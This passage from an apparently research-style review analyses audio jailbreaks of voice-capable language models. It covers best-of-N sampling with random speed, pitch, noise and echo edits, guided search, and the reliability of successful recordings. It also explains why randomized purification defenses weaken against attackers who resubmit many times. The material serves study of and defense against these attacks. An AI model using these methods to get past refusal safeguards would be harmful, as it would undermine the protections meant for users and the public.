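Feng and colleagues didn't include a plain-repetition control, which most studies would need to tell how much the changes contributed. But the models ran as if at temperature 0, and the unaltered recording was already the first of the 20 attempts, so sending the same file 19 more times would have produced nearly identical answers. The success rate would probably have stayed close to 7.1%, so most of the increase must come from the changes to the audio. The study doesn't show what would happen at ordinary temperatures, where random sampling would probably add successes.

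The 45.8% result for voice changes is harder to interpret because the researchers varied language as well as accent, emotion and age. Of the 2,000 recordings, 1,717 were in a language other than English, and a model may refuse less consistently in Korean or Italian than in English, whoever is speaking. The study doesn't separate the effect of translation from the effects of the other changes.

The grading could also have inflated both results. A language model judged the answers, and a request counted as a success if any of its 20 answers was flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, a model that never complied would still appear to have an attack success rate of about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). The real error rate must be much lower, at least for clear refusals, because when Qwen3-Omni received 20 waveform versions of each of 100 requests, the grader flagged answers to only one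 request. The grader also agreed well with human judges on a sample of answers (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers used milder changes than Hughes and colleagues did, and replaced recordings that Whisper could no longer transcribe accurately enough. They therefore wasted few attempts on unintelligible audio, but also tried a narrower range of sounds.

Changing the words can be more effective than changing the waveform. Rewriting each request as a role-play scenario and submitting it once had an average success rate of 37.6%, compared with 22.3% for 20 waveform versions. Anyone who can write such a scenario may have little use for random audio changes on these models. Audio changes are a bigger problem for a defender who filters the words, because they leave the wording of the request intact.

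### How weak edits add up

*Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured single edits on a much larger scale. The researchers converted 4,700 harmful questions to speech, made 20 edited versions of each, and submitted every version once. They tested nine models, using a smaller sample for GPT-4o-Audio to save money. On that model, no edit raised the success rate by more than 1.7 percentage points, which fits the small effects Hughes and colleagues found.

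The edits had much larger effects on some open models, and not always in the attacker's favor. On the more openly harmful questions, adding machine noise raised the success rate on SALMONN-13B by 28.6 points, while speeding up the speech lowered it by 22.9 points. Speeding up the speech raised the rate by 14.3 points on the smaller SALMONN-7B. On Qwen2-Audio, nearly every edit made the attack less successful.

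The researchers then chose 262 questions and made 32 versions of each by combining changes in speed, volume, background noise and voice. They used a fixed set of combinations instead of random draws, but counted success as in best-of-N sampling. The attack success rate rose from 13.3% to 48.8% on Qwen2-Audio, from 31.6% to 85.1% on SALMONN-7B, and from 0.7% to 8.4% on GPT-4o-Audio.

Qwen2-Audio did badly here even though nearly every edit had made it safer on its own. Each version can have a low success rate while all of them together have a high one, if different versions work on different questions. Suppose each of the 32 versions got harmful answers to only 3 questions in 100, compared with about 13 for the unedited recording. If no two versions worked on the same question, together they would succeed on 96. In practice the successes overlap a good deal, so the total is lower.

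The main results don't include a control that repeats the unchanged audio, and the models ran with their default settings. Where those settings include random sampling, some of the increase would have come from asking 32 times instead of once. The 8.4% for GPT-4o-Audio doesn't contradict the 71% that Hughes and colleagues reported for GPT-4o Realtime, because they allowed 225 times as many attempts and tested a different service with a different grader.

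To see why models differ, Cheng and colleagues mapped the internal representations of recordings with single edits. In all three models they examined, the audio encoder grouped the recordings by type of edit rather than by meaning. Inside Qwen2-Audio's language model, the recordings regrouped by meaning within the first eight layers, while in SALMONN-7B they were still grouped by edit in the last layer. This fits with Qwen2-Audio's greater resistance to single edits. The researchers suggest that combined edits might overwhelm this regrouping, but that is a guess, because they mapped only single edits.

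### Searching instead of sampling

*Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced random draws with a guided search. Its benchmark, AJailBench, contains 1,495 spoken prompts whose wording was already designed to get past refusals. To find answers as unlike a standard refusal as possible, a program tried combinations of edits on each prompt and used the earlier results to choose the next ones. The researchers limited the edits to preserve the meaning and checked by hand that the recordings were still intelligible.

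The paper counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase, such as "Sorry, I can't". Separately, a language model judged whether each answer violated a content policy. The two measures moved in opposite directions:

| Model | No refusal phrase: before | No refusal phrase: after | Policy violation: before | Policy violation: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6% | 43.3% | 57.7% | 47.1% |
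| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% | 52.6% | 66.4% | 53.7% |
| DiVA | 58.0% | 67.4% | 58.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% | 73.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 31.4% | 35.0% | 24.9% |

After the search, all five models refused less often, but they also gave fewer answers that violated the policy, and their answers were less relevant to the prompts. One likely explanation is that the edits sometimes made the models misinterpret the audio and reply to something other than the request. Such a reply isn't a refusal, but it doesn't give the attacker what they wanted. The search rewarded any answer that didn't sound like a refusal, so it could easily have favored edits that caused these replies.

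The columns in this comparison may also not all cover the same prompts, because the "before" figures for policy violations match those for the full benchmark but the "before" figures for refusals don't. The results are therefore weak evidence that guided edits extract more harmful information. They also don't show whether guided search beats random sampling, because the main experiments don't compare the two with the same number of attempts.

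### Newer commercial models

The evidence on later commercial models comes from attacks that don't use repeated sampling. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-Audio with single edits and one combination of edits. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. Adding an echo to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics gave attack success rates of 75.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74.0% on GPT-4o-Audio, where unedited speech succeeded 25.0% of the time. For general harmful requests, most edits succeeded less than 10% of the time.

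A 49-point jump from an echo is very hard to reconcile with the gains of a few points that Hughes and Cheng and their colleagues measured for many kinds of single edits. The questions may explain part of the difference. A technical question can be close to the line between acceptable and harmful, where a small disturbance could more easily change the answer and the grader's verdict is also less certain.

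Kumar and colleagues report that changing the pitch or volume worked about as well as the echo. The volume result is surprising because a louder recording has almost the same normalized spectrogram unless it clips. The result would be more convincing if they had also resubmitted the unedited recordings as a control and had human readers check the flagged answers.

*AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio-language models, tested models on spoken jailbreak prompts that other researchers had written to attack GPT-4o. The December 2024 version of GPT-4o Audio refused 99.4% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.9%. The evaluation suggests that OpenAI may have fixed this weakness after the original attack became public. Such a fix wouldn't necessarily help against random changes, because each attempt uses a recording the developer has never encountered.

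Emotional delivery can also make a jailbreak more likely to succeed, even when the words stay the same. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (July 2026), requests spoken with strong emotion got harmful answers from GPT-4o in 15 of 95 cases (15.8%), compared with 1.5% to 2.1% for control recordings with the same transcript. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, emotional delivery succeeded 21.2% of the time. Both models were already old when the paper appeared.

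None of these studies ran best-of-N sampling on the commercial voice models on sale in late 2026. Those models may refuse plain requests more reliably than GPT-4o did in 2024, but they could still be vulnerable to repeated sampling. In Jailbreak-AudioBench, GPT-4o-Audio refused nearly every plain request but gave harmful answers to 22 of the 262 questions when it was given 32 edited versions of each.

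## Why can one change break a jailbreak and create another?

A recording that jailbreaks a model once usually fails when the attacker sends it again. Hughes and colleagues took recordings that had jailbroken Gemini 1.5 Flash during best-of-N sampling and submitted each one 200 more times at temperature 1. The median reliability, meaning the share of repeats that got a harmful answer, was near 2%. A few reliable recordings pulled the average up to about 15%.

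The researchers also made small changes to the successful recordings and submitted those:

| What they submitted | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| The successful file, unchanged | 14.57% |
| A new file made with the same settings, which sounds identical | 9.66% |
| The request with a spoken "please" and "thanks" added, then the same settings | 2.45% |
| The request sped up by 10%, then the same settings | about 1.5% |

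The identical-sounding file differs because the software that changes the speed does not work in exactly the same way each time. Running it again slightly altered more than half of the waveform's samples. No listener would notice, yet the success rate fell by a third, or five points. A few files that work reliably could explain that drop, but could hardly explain the tenfold drop after a small change of speed.

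### Luck in the answer and luck in the recording

A submission can succeed because the model happened to sample a compliant answer, or because the random changes produced a version that the model is less likely to refuse. Retesting helps separate the two.

A hypothetical request might get a harmful answer 2% of the time, averaged over all random versions of the recording and all random draws of the answer. This average is the request's per-attempt success probability. Two models could have the same average for different reasons. With model A, every version has a 2% chance of working. With model B, 96% of versions never work and the other 4% work half the time.

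An attacker who sends a new version at every attempt does equally well against both. For the same reason, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, can forecast large attacks on text models by giving each request a single probability, without describing its versions. The models differ when the attacker keeps the first version that works and sends it again. It works 2% of the time against model A and 50% of the time against model B. Because the attacker is more likely to find a version the more often it works, the expected reliability is the average of the squared probabilities divided by the average probability, or

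reliability = average + variance / average

where the average and the variance are taken over all versions of the request. For model B that is 0.02 + 0.0096 / 0.02 = 0.50.

Suppose a defender collects successful recordings, alters each one at random and counts how many still work. The starting success rate is 100%, because the collection contains only successes. Against model A, 2% of the altered recordings work, but 2% would also have worked if sent again unchanged. The alteration therefore had no effect on the success rate, even though the drop from 100% makes it look as if it stopped 98% of the attacks. Against model B, 50% of the recordings would work again unchanged and only 2% work after the alteration, so the alteration does help.

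Gemini 1.5 Flash falls between these extremes. Resubmission alone cut the success rate from 100% to 14.57%, and the 10% speed-up removed another 13 points. Without the resubmission control, the speed-up would have appeared to cause the whole 98.5-point drop, but about 85 of those points come from selecting recordings that had worked once. The last 13 points must reflect sensitivity to the recording, because both rates come from fresh answers. They are also a kind of return to the average, because the attacker kept each recording for having worked. It was therefore probably better than similar versions, and even a small change loses that advantage.

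The average itself seems to be very low. The 480 random combinations of settings that Hughes and colleagues tried on every request produced 76,320 recordings. From these results they built a dataset containing every success and an equal number of failures, 1,804 recordings in all. If it covers one complete run, there were 902 successes, or about 1.2% of all attempts. The sped-up jailbreaks, at about 1.5%, had therefore fallen most of the way back to the rate for a random version. (The comparison is loose, because the 1.2% includes requests that no version broke.)

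A random change can break a jailbreak or create one, depending on the recording it is applied to. If a defender randomly alters a recording that has worked, the result will probably be an ordinary version, which the model nearly always refuses. If an attacker alters a recording that the model has refused, the result is also an ordinary version, but it has a roughly 1 in 85 chance of working.

An attacker calculates optimized perturbations instead of finding them by luck, so they can be much more reliable when sent again unchanged. Purification can therefore have more of a real effect on them, but it can still only lower the success rate to the average for altered recordings. In SpeechGuard, plain hiss alone got harmful answers to as many as 22% of the recordings within three tries.

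Selection can also pick out answers that the grader wrongly marked as successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and about 42% when the researchers read them informally. These grading errors will usually fail on retest too. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by reading the flagged answers themselves.

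### How irregular are refusals?

The best way to measure both kinds of luck is to make many versions of each request and submit every version many times. Biroli (2026) did this with text models in *Escaping Alignment*, making 100 versions of each of 400 harmful requests and collecting 300 answers to each version. Most of the experiments added random noise to the vectors that represent the words inside the model, which is only loosely similar to adding noise to audio.

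Versions of the same request differed greatly in how often they worked. Biroli models the success probability of one version as

p = exp(−α − η / T)

where α is the request's basic resistance, η is an extra resistance that varies at random between versions, and T is the sampling temperature. For a typical request to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, his fitted values imply an average success probability of 1.3% and a reliability of 6.2%. A version that has worked once is therefore nearly five times as likely to work as a random one, and still fails about 15 times in 16.

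The absolute rates depend heavily on the grader. When people checked the answers that Biroli's main grader had flagged from a smaller model in the same family, they judged only 14% harmful. The overall pattern held with a stricter grader.

Models also respond less consistently to some requests than to others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small text models, 20 times each, changing only the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts did not get the same verdict (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) every time. Verdicts varied most for copyright requests, which Hughes and colleagues left out of their experiments. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) also found differences between types of request when it varied the wording for two GPT-4-series models. Overall compliance was only 4–5%, but refusals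 flipped more than 20% of the time for some kinds of text and never for executable malware.

How hard a jailbreak is depends partly on the request. When Hughes and colleagues ranked spoken requests by how many of the 480 audio settings produced a jailbreak, the rankings for Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro had a correlation of 0.58 for human voices. But the settings transferred poorly between requests, so an attacker can have some idea of which requests will be easy without knowing which audio changes to apply.

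The researchers tried to predict successful versions from the six augmentation settings and Whisper's encoding of the original recording. They scored the predictions by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.65 with both inputs and 0.68 without the original recording. This improvement is unsurprising because every request contributed as many successes as failures, so the original recording alone doesn't indicate which versions worked.

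A score of 0.68 on about 540 test recordings is poor but clearly better than chance, so the settings matter somewhat. Even knowing each version's exact success probability would not give a score of 1, because a version with a 10% chance of success fails nine times in ten. With the spread that Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best possible score for a typical request would be about 0.90.

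Hughes and colleagues also looked for a difference in Whisper's encodings of the altered recordings. They reduced the encodings to three dimensions and used a clustering program to divide them into two groups, but successes and failures were thoroughly mixed. This is only weak evidence that no difference exists, because Gemini may encode sound differently from Whisper, and a clustering program picks out the largest differences between recordings, whether or not they affect refusal.

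The difference may also appear only later in the computation. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied five open audio-language models. They identified a pattern of activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, removed it from one point in the model at a time, and measured the change in the margin between first words that refuse and first words that comply. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the pattern from a middle layer of the language model lowered the margin by 7.10, while removing the corresponding pattern at the adapter lowered it by only 0.013. When they used more naturally worded harmless requests for comparison, the middle-layer effect shrank to 1.79, still far larger than the effect at the adapter.

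Biroli's results agree with this. He could predict 69% of the held-out variance in success between versions of a request from the late layers of a text model, but none of the variance from the input layer. Two recordings with very similar encodings could therefore still lead to different answers, although neither study tested this with randomly altered speech.

### What happens without one kind of luck?

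Hughes and colleagues ran the attack with a fixed augmentation, so that only the model's answers varied by chance, and at temperature 0, where the chance variation was mostly in the recordings. The attack still worked in both tests, so both kinds of variation contribute.

Model B shows why an attacker does better by varying the recording than by resending the same one. Either way, a single attempt has a 2% chance of working on average. If the attacker picks one version at random and sends it 100 times, there is a 96% chance that this version never works, so the attack succeeds at most 4% of the time. With a new random version each time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

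Augmenting recordings raised the success rate three- to fivefold over 500 attempts, compared with leaving them unaltered. Some or all of that gain could come from variety alone, so it doesn't prove that the model refuses an altered recording less often than a plain one on average.

More randomness doesn't always help the attacker. On Gemini Flash, a temperature of 1 worked better than 1.2, perhaps because answers become less coherent at higher temperatures.

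Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the attack's success rate more on audio than on text, where the drop ranged from 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 on Gemini Pro. Hughes and colleagues suspect this is because the incoming audio is filtered. If so, success on audio depends more on randomness in the model's answer, which fits the lower reliability of audio jailbreaks (15%, compared with 30% for text).

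But the audio runs in this comparison had only 1,200 attempts, while the text runs had 10,000, and over a long run even a large change in per-attempt success may barely change the overall success rate. For example, if the lower temperature halves a request's per-attempt success probability from 0.2% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success falls from 91% to 70% after 1,200 attempts but stays at almost 100% after 10,000. The difference between audio and text might therefore be smaller in runs of equal length.

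### Has safety training missed altered audio?

A rival explanation is that models learn to refuse typed requests and clean speech, but get little or no safety training on speech that is fast, high-pitched and mixed with music. If so, altered recordings work because safety training barely covered them, if at all, and training on more kinds of altered speech would solve the problem.

Hughes and colleagues found that effective combinations of settings tended to cluster, and similarly guessed that models become vulnerable when audio is further from what they are used to. The clusters are weak evidence for this because the analysis included only settings that had worked and used a method that always divides data into clusters. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 2.0 and DiVA resisted single edits but often failed against best-of-N combinations. This may be because single edits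 are familiar from training and combinations are not, but best-of-N sampling also gives the attacker more attempts.

Stronger support comes from studies of the models' internals. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined successful audio jailbreaks on six models. Simple classifiers could still distinguish the harmful requests from harmless ones using the language model's middle and late layers, yet the probability of refusal words stayed near zero. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that models further trained on harmless audio likewise still detected harmful content but stopped refusing it. The models may thus recognize a harmful request without having learned to refuse it in that form. However, the classifiers in *AEGIS* may have picked up other differences between the attack recordings and the harmless ones, such as style.

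In *Rebellion*, Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2-Audio to reason about safety using ordinary harmful requests. The model then gave no harmful answers to plain spoken requests, but still gave them to 50.6% of rephrased requests and 26.3% of requests with an optimized noise attached. When they instead trained the model to stay safe under the worst small shifts in its internal activity, those two rates fell to 0% and 1.3%. Standard safety training had therefore left gaps that different training could close. However, the study did not test random augmentations, and its method may also make refusals less irregular, so we can't use its results to decide which of the two explanations is right.

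Some of the audio results are hard to explain by coverage alone. A file that sounds identical to a successful one is just as unfamiliar to the model, but such files worked less often. Hughes and colleagues also saw no clear trend as they changed the volume (from a hundredth to a hundred times the original) or the pitch (by up to ten semitones). If unfamiliarity alone explained the results, stronger changes should have worked better, at least until the words became unclear. Added noise worked best when the speech remained louder than the noise. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, nearly every edit made Qwen2-Audio safer when applied alone, but 32 versions with combined edits together broke far more requests than the plain recording did.

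Gaps in training coverage could still explain why some models do badly with a whole class of sounds. Machine noise, for example, raised the success rate on SALMONN-13B by 28.6 points in a single attempt. The two explanations are compatible, because these gaps could raise the average success probability for a type of audio, while irregular refusals would make some versions of a request work much more often than others.

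A training experiment could distinguish gaps in training coverage from irregular model behavior. Researchers could train one copy of an open model to refuse harmful requests with altered speed and pitch, and give a second copy the same amount of extra safety training on unaltered speech. They would then test both copies on speech with altered speed, altered pitch, added noise or added music, submitting each file many times. If coverage is the main problem, the first copy should improve mostly on speed and pitch, and the versions of each request should become about equally safe. If the model still behaves irregularly on the changes used in training, some versions of a request should jailbreak it much more often than others.

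Comparable training already exists for text. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to treat a disguised request as it would the plain one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the same idea and describes jailbreaking as "a failure of invariance", meaning the harmful intent stays the same while the answer changes. For audio, the plain recording could serve as the reference and its random augmentations as the disguised versions.

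## What happens to the odds when the attacker can try again?

Most of the purification experiments ran each hostile recording through the defense once, but an attacker with an account can send the same file again. A randomized defense draws new random numbers each time it processes an input, so it alters the file differently on every attempt. The defender's risk is therefore the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

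### One recording, many attempts

Let q be the per-attempt success probability, averaged over the defender's random changes, the model's sampling and anything the attacker draws afresh each time. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − q)^N, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^N

As an invented example, suppose an optimized recording jailbreaks an undefended model 90% of the time, and random changes to the audio cut that to 5%. The defense would look excellent in a test that allowed only one attempt. But the chance that 45 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%, so an attacker who sends the file 45 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

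Now suppose a model refuses a plain spoken request every time it receives the original recording. The same defense alters the recording at random, and 0.2% of the altered versions get a harmful answer. Over 500 attempts, the defense raises the attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful answer from zero to 63% (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰).

Few real models are that consistent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that a model that refuses a request once may still give a harmful answer when the request is repeated, because its own sampling already gives some requests a q above zero. The defender's random changes can then raise or lower q.

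When q is small, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−Nq), which depends only on the product of N and q. Halving q therefore doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs for the same odds, but the extra attempts may not cost much. Hughes and colleagues report that best-of-N sampling on typed requests, with 100 attempts, cost $9 on GPT-4o and had a 50% success rate.

The attack success rate from a single run isn't enough to work out q for any particular recording. In SpeechGuard, noise at 60 decibels cut the success rate on one Flan-T5 model to 5.0%. If every recording had a 5% chance of working, 45 attempts at each would succeed on about 90% of them. If instead 5% of the recordings worked every time and the rest never did, further attempts would add nothing. The published figure fits both cases, and the truth is probably somewhere in between.

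### The nag factor

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness the "nag factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker sends the same input over and over, and only needs to see whether each attempt worked. The attempts can also come from a group of people who share one file.

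The proof compares two versions of a defense. One draws new random numbers for every submission, while the other draws them once and reuses them for every submission. Let p be the chance that a random draw stops a particular input. Both versions stop a single submission of that input with probability p, because the fixed draw was also random.

When an attacker submits the same input N times, a defense that draws new random changes each time stops every submission with probability p^N, where p is the probability of stopping one. A defense that always changes the same input in the same way either stops every submission or none, so its probability stays at p. Since p^N is never larger than p, fresh draws can't do better than a fixed draw against this attacker. With p = 0.95 and 45 submissions, the defense stops all 45 about 10% of the time with fresh draws and 95% of the time with a fixed draw.

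This is an average over the draws the defender might fix. An unlucky fixed draw lets a given input through every time, even when fresh draws would have stopped most submissions. The proof also assumes that the whole system is fixed and that the attacker never changes the file. A voice service that fixed its audio changes but still sampled its answers at random would only partly meet the first assumption, and an attacker can easily change the file.

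Lucas and colleagues illustrated the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They used randomized smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returns the majority answer. For each test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, divided the results into groups, and took a vote within each group to measure how often the vote was wrong. For comparison, they built a deterministic version that uses the same noise patterns for every prediction.

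An image counted as safe only if the system classified it correctly on every attempt. As the attacker made more attempts, the randomized version's accuracy kept falling, while the deterministic version's stayed the same. The randomized version was less robust for every number of copies tested, including the 100 used in the original method.

The researchers calculated the decline by raising each image's measured p to the power N, so the experiment doesn't test the formula independently. It does show that enough images had a p between 0 and 1 for the effect to matter. If every image had been classified always correctly or always incorrectly, the two lines would have coincided. The experiment involved only image classifiers, where any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. Someone attacking a voice model needs a particular kind of answer, so the experiment doesn't show how large the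 effect would be there.

With model B in the previous section, an attacker did better by sending fresh versions of a recording than by resending one. Biroli proves that resubmitting one randomly chosen version can never beat sending fresh versions, for the same number of attempts. With two attempts the algebra is short. If p now stands for the chance that a particular version works, and q is the average of p over all versions, then

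chance that two fresh versions both fail = (1 − q)²

chance that one version fails twice = (1 − q)² + variance of p

The second probability is never smaller than the first, because a variance can't be negative. A randomized defense creates a fresh version each time an attacker sends the same file, so the attacker gets the benefit of fresh versions without any effort.

### Why success over many requests follows a power law

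If every harmful request had the same q, each further attempt would shrink the share of unbroken requests by the same factor. The unbroken share would fall exponentially and soon reach practically zero. Hughes and colleagues found a much slower decline, which they fitted with a power law:

−log(success rate) = aN^(−b)

The logarithm is natural. At high success rates, the left side nearly equals the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded (at 90% success it is 0.105, and that share is 0.10). The constant a sets the success rate at the first attempt, and b determines how quickly further attempts help. A tenfold increase in N multiplies the left side by 10^(−b).

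*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) lists fitted values of a and b for typed requests. For GPT-4o, a is 3.639 and b is 0.395, which implies success rates of about 3% at one attempt, 55% at 100 and 91% at 10,000. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, a is 6.296 and b is 0.256, which implies about 0.2%, 14% and 55%. The measured rates at 10,000 attempts were slightly lower, at 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

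The slow decline arises because q varies enormously between requests. To see how, imagine 100 requests in four groups of 25, with q at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The average q is 2.8%. The table compares this mixture with 100 requests that all have the average q:

| Attempts per request | Success rate, mixture | Success rate, all requests equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 24.5% |
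| 100 | 43.5% | 94.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.2% | 100.0% |
| 10,000 | 90.8% | 100.0% |

Within each group, the share of requests still unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But the easy requests are soon broken, so later successes have to come from harder ones. Up to 1,000 attempts, each tenfold increase roughly halves −log(success rate) for the groups combined, as a power law with b near 0.3 would. After that, −log(success rate) falls faster because there is no fifth group of still harder requests.

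This pattern doesn't depend on having four groups. After N attempts, the attacker has probably broken most requests with q well above 1/N and few with q well below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share with q below 1/N. If q were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected unbroken share would be the average of (1 − q)^N over all requests, which is exactly 1/(N + 1). For large N, this is close to a power law with b = 1.

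Schaeffer and colleagues prove that success follows a power law with exponent b when the density of requests near q = 0 is proportional to q^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only then. For the six commercial models with fitted values, b lies between 0.26 and 0.49. An exponent below 1 means the density rises as q approaches 0, so very hard requests are plentiful. The rule also explains why Llama 3 8B was jailbroken faster than any power law predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had broken every request within the permitted attempts, leaving no slow tail.

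They also plotted each request separately and found the exponential decline that the formula predicts. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they estimated each curve from the total numbers of attempts and successes, ignoring their order. That method gives a nearly exponential curve even if successes came in clusters.

Researchers disagree about how exactly the power law holds. In a run with 10,000 noisy versions of each of 400 typed requests, Biroli found that the exponent kept changing, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred or thousand. It starts low partly because he measured how fast the unbroken share falls, and that share has to start out nearly flat when most requests are still unbroken. But the exponent also never levels off at high N, which is harder to reconcile with a fixed value. Biroli also argues that the very steep decline at the end of such runs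 comes from the limited number of test requests. Eventually only the hardest one is left, and the curve follows that request's own exponential decline, as in the last row of the table above.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, that a straight line through the early points of such a curve can give misleading forecasts. The points come from the same set of attempts, so they aren't independent, and a trend that dominates the early attempts may fade later.

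The power law also assumes that the success rate approaches 100%, because aN^(−b) always shrinks toward zero as N grows. Hughes and colleagues say that best-of-N sampling may eventually jailbreak any request, but that this needs confirmation at much larger N. Some requests could have a q of exactly zero. A request with a q of 1 in 100,000 would fail on all 7,200 attempts 93% of the time, so the two would be hard to distinguish in an experiment of that size. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024), which deals with mathematics and coding problems, allows for a ceiling below 100%.

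A ranking based on one attempt may change when the attacker can try again. In their statistical study of text models, Feng and colleagues compared random changes to typed requests with another attack, ADV-LLM. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes succeeded less often than ADV-LLM with one attempt but more often with 15. The ranking of two defenses could change in the same way. A defense that fails almost every time on a few requests and almost never on the rest may look worse after one attempt than a defense that fails occasionally on every request, but it may let fewer requests through after many attempts.

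### When both sides make random changes

An attacker who uses best-of-N sampling already varies the recording. If x is the original recording, A the attacker's random change and D the defender's, an undefended model receives A(x) and a defended one receives D(A(x)). Both sides draw new random changes at every attempt, so the repeated-attempt formula still applies, with q replaced by q′, the average success probability over all combinations of A and D. The added randomness helps the defender only if q′ is lower than q.

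With the usual augmentations, two random changes in a row often amount to one change of the same kind. If the attacker speeds a recording up by 10% and the defender slows the result down by 5%, the model hears speech that is 4.5% faster than the original (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). Pitch shifts add up, and volume changes multiply. Two unrelated noises of equal power make one noise of twice the power, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by 3 decibels. The defended model therefore receives recordings much like those the attacker would have sent without the defense, though from a somewhat wider range.

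As the previous section explained, altering a recording that has already worked will probably break it, but that doesn't stop an attacker who sends a new recording each time. The defender's change makes some recordings fail that would have worked and others work that would have failed. If the two effects balance, q′ equals q and the attacker needs the same number of attempts as before.

In none of the audio experiments described so far did both the attacker and the defender make random changes. Biroli's text data allow a rough calculation, because he tested one small model with random noise of six different strengths. The squares of independent noise strengths add up, so noise of strength 1 from an attacker and 0.75 from a defender gives a total strength of 1.25 (1² + 0.75² = 1.25²).

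If Biroli's weakest noise is strength 1, each attempt at the typical request succeeded with probability 0.1% at strength 1 and 0.5% at strength 1.25. A defender whose noise raised the total from 1 to 1.25 would thus have made each attempt about five times as likely to work. Against an attacker who already used strength 2, a defender adding noise of strength 1.5 would have raised the total to 2.5 and lowered the probability from 4.5% to 3.2%. But an attacker who knew about the defense could reduce their own noise to about 1.3, returning the total to 2 and the probability to 4.5%.

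These percentages come from an automated grader that was far more lenient than human judges, and Biroli notes that answers become less coherent when the noise is strong. The percentages also don't directly measure effects on sound. Still, the calculation shows how a defender's noise can help a cautious attacker and why it may do little against one who can adjust.

A defender can lower the average by pushing the total change beyond the range in which the attack works. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, very fast speech almost never produced a jailbreak. But a change that keeps the model from understanding attackers would probably keep it from understanding customers too. The alternative is a change the attacker can't offset, such as one that removes variation from the recording instead of adding more.

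A large reduction in q lowers the success rate much less when the attacker can try again. If a defense cut q to a tenth for every request, an attacker would need about ten times as many attempts to get the same results, so 10,000 attempts would achieve what 1,000 did before. At 10,000 attempts, the success rate would fall from 91% to 79% on the fitted curve for typed requests to GPT-4o, and from 55% to 34% on the curve for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The defense might well be worth having, but a single-attempt test would overstate its effect against repeated attempts by showing that it stopped 90% of attacks.

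An attacker who optimizes recordings can design them around the defense and also try repeatedly. In SpeechGuard, perturbations computed with the noise defense in place succeeded 68.2% of the time. If every recording had that chance on each attempt, at least one of three attempts would succeed 97% of the time.

### Where independence fails

Kazdan and colleagues state that the repeated-attempt formula applies only when attempts are independent and each has the same probability q of success. They exclude methods that use earlier results, such as rewriting a jailbreak after each refusal. An attacker who learns from refusals can raise q and succeed sooner than the formula predicts. A service can reduce q to zero by suspending the account or fixing the weakness partway through.

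The formula also overestimates the chance of success when the rate used is an average over different recordings. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to have either of two optimized files. Against the defense, one works 10% of the time and the other never does. The average is 5%, which would give a 90% chance of success in 45 attempts. The true chance is just under 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the attacker is resubmitting the file that never works. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is true here only once we know which file the attacker has.

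Attempts can also resemble one another in less obvious ways. Hughes and colleagues used the same three background recordings throughout, so their versions varied less than they would have with new sounds each time. The q they measured is therefore specific to those recordings, though reusing them doesn't invalidate the formula for an attacker who does the same.

Levi models correlated attempts using an "effective number of independent trials", in which attempt number i counts as i^(−κ) of an independent attempt. The parameter κ measures how quickly additional attempts count for less. At κ = 0, every attempt counts fully. At κ = 0.5, 45 attempts count as about 12 independent ones, so the optimized recording with a 5% chance per attempt would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 90%.

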